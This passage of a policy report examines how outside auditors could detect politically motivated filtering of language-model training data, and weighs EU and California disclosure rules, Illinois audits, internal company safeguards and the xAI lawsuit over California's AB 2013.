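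The two methods gave different results for models that had gone through ordinary unlearning, without locked layers. Probes found no more trace of the facts in these models than in a model that had never been taught them, but the unlearned models relearned the facts much faster. An auditor who used only probes might wrongly conclude that the developer had filtered the facts out of the corpus.

The models' probabilities were another useful clue. A small model that had never learned a person's birthplace typically gave the right city a probability of about one in 8,000, while suppressed models gave it less than one in a trillion. A probability that low is hard to explain unless somebody trained the model to avoid the fact. To know what probability to expect, Kaleem needed a model that had never learned the fact, which an outsider auditing a commercial model will seldom have. The facts were also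 single words about invented people, and these are much easier to test than the history of a protest.

Quick relearning is fairly good evidence that the knowledge was already there, but slow relearning is much weaker evidence of a filter. In *DETER*, the model trained against medical text learned medicine more slowly than the filtered one, and it still did worse on medical questions after the longest retraining the researchers tried.

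Long training on other material can also erase the difference. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that learned artificial rules and were then trained further without some of them. At first, the networks could relearn most of the omitted rules much faster than a new network could learn them. After long enough training without those rules, this advantage disappeared. Slow relearning could therefore result from a filter, suppression during pretraining, or the loss of knowledge the model once had.

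### Searching and sampling the corpus

An auditor who has the corpus can look for the missing texts directly. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that compares a model's answer with the full training data of the OLMo 2 models, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool highlights the parts of the answer that match a training document word for word and displays those documents. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) presents a tool that searches internet-scale text collections for exact strings.

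These tools can quickly show whether a slogan or a dissident's name appears in a corpus, but exact matching fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested searches for the original code after renaming the variables in snippets. On longer snippets, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked in the results. Exact matching would have the same difficulty with web pages that a developer had rewritten, or with translations. The auditor also needs the sampling weights, because a search does not reveal reweighting.

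Finding a name does not establish which view the documents take, so somebody has to read a sample. Consider again the filter that keeps a tenth of the critical texts on a topic and all the others:

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| All documents | 1,000,000,000 | 999,730,000 |
| Documents on the topic | 1,000,000 (0.1%) | 730,000 (0.073%) |
| Critical documents on the topic | 300,000 (30%) | 30,000 (4%) |
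| Random documents needed to find 100 on the topic | 100,000 | 137,000 |

A hundred documents on the topic are enough to reveal the change. About four of them would be critical after filtering, compared with about 30 before. If the true share were still 30%, the chance of finding four or fewer in a sample of 100 would be less than one in a billion.

Those hundred documents are hard to find. Someone who drew documents at random from the filtered corpus would have to read about 137,000, which at a minute each would take more than a year of full-time work. A keyword search would find them in moments, but the choice of keywords can distort the result. Critics and officials often use different names for the same event, so a search for the official name would find too few critical texts even in an unfiltered corpus.

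The auditor also needs the unfiltered text, because the critical share might already have been 4% before filtering. The auditor must also read more documents to detect a weaker filter. An 80% chance of detecting a drop from 30% to 25%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, would require about 1,250 documents on the topic from each version of the text.

A few developers have published what is needed for this comparison. O'Brien and colleagues released their data and models, including an unfiltered baseline and several filtered versions. Dodge and colleagues similarly rebuilt C4 without the word list used to filter it. For other corpora, the auditor can start from Common Crawl and repeat whatever steps the developer has disclosed.

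The main risk in such a comparison is mistaking the effect of another filter for political filtering. Because ordinary filters remove most of a web crawl, the auditor should compare the share of each side's documents that survives. Suppose a quality filter removed half of the texts on both sides, and a political filter then removed 90% of the remaining critical texts. The developer would have kept 5% of the critical texts and 50% of the others, still a tenfold difference. But if the critics mostly wrote on forums and the government's supporters in newspapers, a quality filter could cause such a difference by itself. The auditor would then have to compare forum posts and newspaper articles separately, or examine the corpus immediately before and after the suspected step.

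### Proving which data produced a model

A developer could publish an untouched corpus and train the model on a different one. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed a way to detect this, which they called Proof-of-Training-Data. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset and uses it to set the model's random starting point and the order of the documents. Changing even one document would produce a different order.
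2. During training, the developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals.
3. Afterwards, the auditor receives the data, the code and the saved copies, and checks whether each copy is unusually good at predicting the documents that the developer claims to have just used.
4. The auditor repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and checks whether the results match.

The new checks take about 1.3% of the computation needed for training, not counting any stretches of training that are repeated. In experiments with a small GPT-2 model, they detected when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the documents in a stretch. The political filter in the example removes 0.027% of the corpus, a share nearly 200 times smaller. Choi and colleagues accept that a practical check will almost certainly miss a dataset that differs from the declared one in only a few documents. The developer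 also has to reveal everything to the auditor, including trade secrets.

Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove facts about its training data without revealing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to a dataset and a model, proves that training on the dataset produced the model, and then answers an auditor's queries with further proofs. An auditor could ask how many documents mention a certain event and get a reliable number without reading any of them.

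For large models, such proofs are still impractical. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that took about 15 minutes to prove one training step of an old image-recognition network. At that speed, proving all 23,852 steps of OLMo 2 1B's midtraining would take more than eight months, even if each step were as simple as the image network's.

Liang and colleagues therefore use a more limited proof, in which the developer commits to a finished model, the auditor chooses some texts, and the developer proves how well the model predicts them without revealing its parameters. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. An auditor could use this for membership inference on a secret model, but the proof does not establish which dataset the developer used.

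*Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes a record of the training run that the developer can add to but nobody can delete from. Outsiders could use it to check whether a particular text was included. The training data must be open for this method to expose a false claim that the developer withheld a text.

An auditor can also use statistical traces to connect a model to a known training run. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) reports that models memorize recent training examples better than earlier ones. If a model predicts a particular run's later examples better than its earlier ones, the model probably came from that run. An auditor who had already examined one company's corpus could use this test to check whether another company's product was based on the model trained on that corpus.

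All of these methods connect a model to a dataset, but a political filter acts before the dataset is final, so a developer who honestly declared the filtered corpus would pass every check. An auditor could expose the filter by comparing that corpus with the unfiltered text, but the developer would have to commit to the unfiltered text as well.

### Why absence is hard to prove and the subject has to come first

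An auditor can prove that a text was in the corpus by finding one matching document, but to prove that its content was absent, the auditor has to rule out every copy, quotation, translation and paraphrase. A search of the complete corpus can come close to proving absence, but tests of the model cannot, because they miss most of the documents the developer used.

A missing page would not prove that there was a filter either, because the publisher might have blocked the crawler, or the page might have appeared after the developer collected the data. To prove that there was a political filter, the auditor has to show that the developer had the text and removed it while keeping comparable texts that took the other side.

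The auditor also has to choose which subject to test before looking at the results. A deleted web page leaves no mark, unlike an inked-out line in a book, so someone who read a random sample of the filtered corpus without suspecting a particular subject would see no sign that anything was missing.

Testing every possible subject creates a different problem, false alarms. If an auditor tested 1,000 subjects in an unfiltered corpus and accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm on each, about 50 would look suspicious by chance. A much stricter standard would prevent this but require a larger sample for each subject. Someone who browsed the results and reported only the most striking subject would make the same error without realising it.

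An auditor who has the corpus from before and after filtering can use the deleted texts to identify subjects the filter may have targeted. Software can rank names and phrases by how often the filter removed documents containing them, and the auditor can then test the highest-ranked subjects on documents left out of the ranking. Without both versions, the auditor has to choose a subject using other sources, such as a government order, a former employee or a list of subjects that censors have targeted before. The auditor should record the chosen subject before testing but keep it from the developer, who could otherwise prepare the model or the data to pass the test.

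## Rules and institutions that could limit misuse

Outsiders could detect a political filter much more easily if developers had to state what they removed and keep the discarded text. The two main laws on disclosing training data, one in the European Union and one in California, require neither. Both mostly cover where the text came from.

### The EU's public summary

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of their training content, using the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). The summary is meant to help people enforce their legal rights, especially copyright, although the notice also mentions researchers and the right to receive information. The Commission's AI Office enforces the rule, and since 2 August 2026 it has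 been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A company must name the large public datasets it used. If it ran its own crawler, it must also list the top 10% of crawled domains by amount of content. Companies have to disclose much less about filtering. They must describe in general terms how they removed illegal content, for example with blacklists or classifiers, but under the form's instructions these measures "do not include data selection practices". The Commission also chose to keep the exact mix of sources and the precise way companies curate their data confidential.

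The form would not expose the filter in the earlier example, which removes 270,000 critical documents from a corpus of one billion. Criticising a government is legal in the EU, so the question about illegal content would not apply. Companies report the size of the corpus only after filtering and only as one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. A newspaper could still appear in the list of domains even if the filter had removed its critical articles. A company that took all its web text from Common Crawl would not have to list any domains.

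One instruction requires a company that used only part of a large public dataset to indicate its "general approach" to selecting that part. A strict regulator could apply this to political filters, but a company might try to satisfy it with the words "quality and safety filtering".

Companies have been slow to disclose even their sources. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026 and assessed them against 242 criteria. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 by August, with about 20 more missing. No company had named the websites it crawled. Most said they used Common Crawl without saying which version, so outsiders could not compare the corpus with the original crawl. The lab gave most summaries a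 C for transparency. But its criteria follow the Commission's form, so a company could get top marks without mentioning a viewpoint filter.

### California's law

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024) addresses the problem more directly. Since January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI offered to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their datasets. One of the twelve required topics is whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose. A company that removed one side of a dispute would therefore have to give some reason, but it would not have to publish the filter's rule, the amount removed or any of the removed text.

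The first disclosures suggest that some companies think they need to write little about filtering. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers it in one sentence, which says the company uses various techniques "to improve the performance and accuracy of our models". Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* lists "quality filtering" and "content filtering" among its steps. These phrases are so broad that they could describe removing spam, nerve-agent recipes or a political party's website.

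AB 2013 has no penalties of its own. California would probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). A false statement of purpose would presumably be easier to punish than a vague one, but officials would need evidence from inside the company to prove it false.

On a more useful form, companies would state what each filter is meant to remove, what share of documents it removed, and who approved it. They could do this without publishing their classifiers, though the accuracy of the answers would still depend on their honesty.

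### Audits that leave out politics

An independent auditor could check a company's answers. The auditor would need the filter rules, including any prompts and thresholds, working copies of the classifiers, and random samples of the removed and remaining text. Ball and Hackemann propose giving independent auditors access to information that companies keep from the public. They suggest an auditor's certificate might help a company attract customers.

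The auditor has to sample each filter's removals separately. Suppose a developer starts with ten billion documents and its filters remove nine billion, including the 270,000 critical ones. A random sample of 10,000 removed documents would probably contain none of the critical ones, because they make up 0.003% of the removals. If the developer had recorded which filter removed each document, the auditor could sample the political filter's removals directly, and nearly every document in that sample would be about the same subject.

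Illinois passed the first US state law to require independent audits of large AI developers. The annual audits begin in January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to undergo audits. The Illinois law has several features that an audit of filters would need. The auditor may have no financial interest in the developer apart from the fee, and the fee cannot depend on the result, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains. The developer must also provide the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

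Illinois's AI safety law does not cover selecting training data for political reasons. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its safety framework, which deals with catastrophic risks, the measures taken against them and the security of unreleased models. If a developer's framework relied on filtering out weapons research, an auditor might examine that filter, but would have no duty to check whether it also removed reports about a protest movement.

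Even if the law were extended to training data, the developer would still choose and pay the auditor, and could hide a filter from them. An auditor reading text in dozens of languages would also need people who understood the politics of each country. Regulators could make auditors less dependent on the developer by assigning them, but this would give the government more influence over the result.

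### Safeguards inside the company

Some safeguards would work before training, when a filter is still easy to correct. No law covered here requires them when data is selected on political grounds, but a company could adopt them voluntarily, and a regulator or large customer could ask for proof that it had.

A company could start by publishing its filtering criteria before it uses them. Tilde published its own only after releasing its model. Publishing the criteria first would make it harder to invent an innocent reason for a filter later, and experts could point out mistakes. Spammers could use the criteria to get around a quality filter, so a company might reasonably publish the purpose and categories but show exact thresholds only to an auditor. The categories would need to be specific, because one such as "harmful content" would be too vague to restrain anyone.

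The company should also keep the removed text, with the name and version of the filter that removed each document. The archive would have to cover every filter, unlike the catalogue of the *Siku Quanshu*, which omitted the works that the censors destroyed. If an average document takes up 5 kilobytes, nine billion documents would take up 45 terabytes, which would cost about $900 a month to store at an assumed price of $20 per terabyte.

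Privacy and copyright are bigger obstacles than cost. Some removed pages contain personal details, pirated books or material that is illegal to possess. For these, the company could keep only the address, the date and the reason for removal. An archive that the company controls is easy to delete, so an outside body should hold a copy or at least a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the Illinois law already makes developers keep unredacted information from safety documents for five years, but this rule doesn't cover text removed from a corpus.

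Before training, staff could test whether a filter treats opposing views differently. They might run it on 500 critical and 500 supportive documents about a government, all taken from the unfiltered text. If the filter kept 300 of the critical documents (60%) and 450 of the supportive ones (90%), it would reduce a critical share of 30% to about 22%, by the formula given earlier. Staff would have to repeat the calculation after reweighting and rewriting.

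This test would catch filters that are biased through carelessness as well as by design, but unequal survival rates are not always wrong. A filter that removes false medical claims will remove more text by opponents of vaccination than by supporters. If one side has flooded the web with copied articles, ordinary deduplication will remove more of its documents. A large difference should lead to a written explanation and a review, not an automatic ban. The company could avoid an awkward result by choosing uncontroversial subjects for the test, so outsiders should choose some of them.

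Appeals would help people who know that a filter has affected them. The EU notice recommends that companies tell rights holders, on request, whether they used content from a given website. A company could also tell publishers what share of their pages its filters had removed and why. It would need to accept appeals only about whole sites, or spammers would overwhelm its staff. A successful appeal might affect only the next model. Ordinary users could hardly appeal against the removal of a text they had never heard of.

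The people who set filtering criteria should not be the ones who gain from them. An owner with a political cause, or a sales team trying to win a government contract, has an interest in a model's political output. A committee whose members serve fixed terms could approve political criteria instead and record any attempt to overrule it. Meta's Oversight Board is one possible template. Such a committee would fail if the owner could choose all its members, cut its budget or ignore it.

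An owner who ignores the committee still needs engineers to build the filter, who may be the only witnesses. Wilson Sonsini reports that some AI employees in California can sue if their employer punishes them for reporting a problem, and can recover their legal fees. Illinois also strengthened protection for whistleblowers. But both states wrote these rules into laws about catastrophic risk, which might not protect an engineer who revealed a political filter. An engineer who reported that a company's AB 2013 summary was false might have a better claim under general employment law. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by explicitly protecting reports of undisclosed filtering.

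### Competing models, open corpora and open weights

If oversight fails, people can still turn to a model without the filter. Ball and Hackemann compare this to journalism, where no newspaper is neutral but readers can choose among many. They argue that no model will be completely neutral either, so governments should prevent any one company or country from dominating the market.

Having many models protects users only if the models are trained on different data. Tilde built most of its corpus from public collections such as HPLT, CulturaX and FineWeb 2. The English collection was too large for its deduplication tool, so Bergmanis and colleagues relied on the original curators' deduplication. Reusing public data saves a great deal of work, but a bias in a popular corpus can spread to many models whose developers never chose it. Governments and foundations could reduce this risk by funding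 several public corpora with different filters, along with the unfiltered text behind them.

Open corpora let outsiders look for missing text, and open weights let them train the model on it. Both already exist, as Olmo 3 and the *Deep Ignorance* models show. They are most useful to people who have technical skills and already suspect an omission.

A serious objection to releasing everything is that a company cannot recall an open-weight model after release, and an archive of removed documents about biological weapons would help somebody who wanted to build them. Filtering can even make openness safer, and a developer might be more willing to release the weights of a model that never learned the most dangerous material.

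The objection justifies restricting access to some removed text, but not keeping the whole archive secret. A developer could publish everything except a narrow category of text about weapons, and let vetted auditors examine that category. The auditors should check it especially carefully, because a censor could hide political text there by labelling it dangerous. They could report, for example, that a tenth of a sample was news about demonstrations without publishing any weapons research.

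### When the state polices bias

A law that banned biased filtering would require officials to decide what counts as biased. The US order on "woke AI" shows how a government can describe its own political preferences as neutrality. Even a rule that filters must keep text from both sides at the same rate would require somebody to choose the subjects, define the sides and decide whether a false claim deserves equal treatment. Companies could also comply by deleting all text on a disputed subject, which would treat both sides equally.

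The First Amendment could block a law against political filtering of training data, because it may protect a company that slants its own model. If courts treated the choice of training data like a newspaper editor's choice of articles, the government could not ban a political filter merely because it was unfair. The case for requiring disclosure is stronger, because a company that has to describe its filter can still use it.

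Elon Musk's company xAI has sued to block AB 2013, California's training data disclosure law, arguing that it forces the company to speak and is an attempt to influence its models' views by targeting their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) includes extracts from the ruling. Bernal found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech, which states can regulate more easily than political speech, and he saw no sign of a plan to censor models. He also said consumers were entitled to avoid a model because they thought its training data was politically biased.

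The ruling is only a preliminary victory for California. Bernal wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of eventually winning, because further evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on 18 November 2026. Popular AI reports that one judge asked where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

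Some free-speech advocates disagree with xAI. The Knight Institute, which is devoted to the First Amendment, argues in *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* that governments should have considerable freedom to require accurate information about commercial products. It also objects to companies deciding what the public learns about their own systems.

The case shows why a stronger law would be harder to defend in court. AB 2013 may be on safer legal ground because it asks for general facts and doesn't mention political views, but for the same reason it offers little protection against a viewpoint filter. A law that made companies report the political effects of their filters would be more useful but easier to challenge, because companies could argue that the government was forcing them to make disputed political statements. Requiring them to disclose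 their exact filtering rules would also strengthen their argument about trade secrets. Bernal rejected that argument partly because xAI had not identified its secrets specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*.

A compromise would require developers to disclose only facts that do not depend on anyone's politics, such as a filter's stated purpose, the number of documents it removed and the name of the person who approved it. Universities, newspapers and advocacy groups could then judge the filter's political effect, using their own lists of subjects. Regulators would check whether the disclosed facts were true without deciding which views a corpus should contain.

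Even neutral disclosure could expose a company to political pressure. If it reported removing a foreign government's propaganda, a domestic politician who sympathised with that government could threaten the company's contracts. Courts could block an explicit order more easily than informal pressure. Publishing officials' requests to change training data alongside companies' filters would make this pressure easier to detect.

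### The same filter under two governments

Suppose the owner of an American AI company orders its engineers to remove nine-tenths of the articles critical of the owner's other businesses from the training data. The company sells its model in California and the EU. Under the rules in force in December 2026, the company need not mention the filter in its EU training-data summary, and it might describe it as "content filtering" in its California one. When audits begin in Illinois, the auditors would not look for it. An engineer could tell a journalist, but might lose their job. Customers could switch to another model if they found out.

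With the stronger safeguards, staff would discover the unequal survival rates before training, and the owner would have to overrule a committee in writing. The company would have to publish the filter's purpose, and an auditor could compare that statement with the removed articles. In the United States, the owner might still have a constitutional right to use the filter, but keeping it secret would risk a penalty for a false disclosure. This would be a substantial improvement, because customers who knew about the filter could choose a different model.

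Now suppose a government orders a company to remove nine-tenths of the texts that criticise the government. It controls the regulator and the courts, and it can imprison an engineer who talks. Several of the safeguards would then help it:

| Safeguard | Private owner under democratic law | State that orders the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Reveals the filter or creates a false statement that officials can punish | The state decides what companies publish |
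| Independent audit | Checks whether the company told the truth | Checks whether the company removed enough |
| Archive of removals | Lets the company restore the text | Becomes a list of forbidden works and their authors |
| Viewpoint test | Warns staff about a slant | Measures how well the censorship works |
| Appeal and separate committee | Can delay or reverse a decision | Answer to the government that gave the order |
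| Whistleblower protection | Protects an engineer's job | Gives no protection inside the country |
| Competing models and open data | Give users an alternative | Survive abroad, and at home where people can reach them |

China's standards already require checks that a company has removed enough material from its training data. Tests that need no help from the developer would still be possible under such rules. Ball and Hackemann want shared tests that cover many countries and look for signs of authoritarian bias as well as a left or right slant. Researchers abroad could run them on any model they can access, though they could seldom tell from the answers alone why the model gave them.

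Foreign disclosure rules could also survive, because a company that wants to sell its model abroad has to deal with foreign regulators. The EU can fine such a company, and US agencies can ask vendors whether they changed a model to satisfy another government. But the AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Baidu. The EU would also struggle to collect a fine from a company that has no office there and only posts its model's weights online. Even if the rules worked, they would mainly inform foreign users.

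People inside the country would depend on copies that the government could not alter, such as public web archives on foreign servers, open corpora, and open-weight models they had already downloaded. Exiles could also use these copies to build a model in the country's own language with the missing text restored. Somebody would have to copy the websites before the government deleted them, and the model would have to be small enough to run on an ordinary computer, because the government could block an online service. As with the Beijing students, free access might not be enough, so the exiles would also have to give people a reason to use the model.
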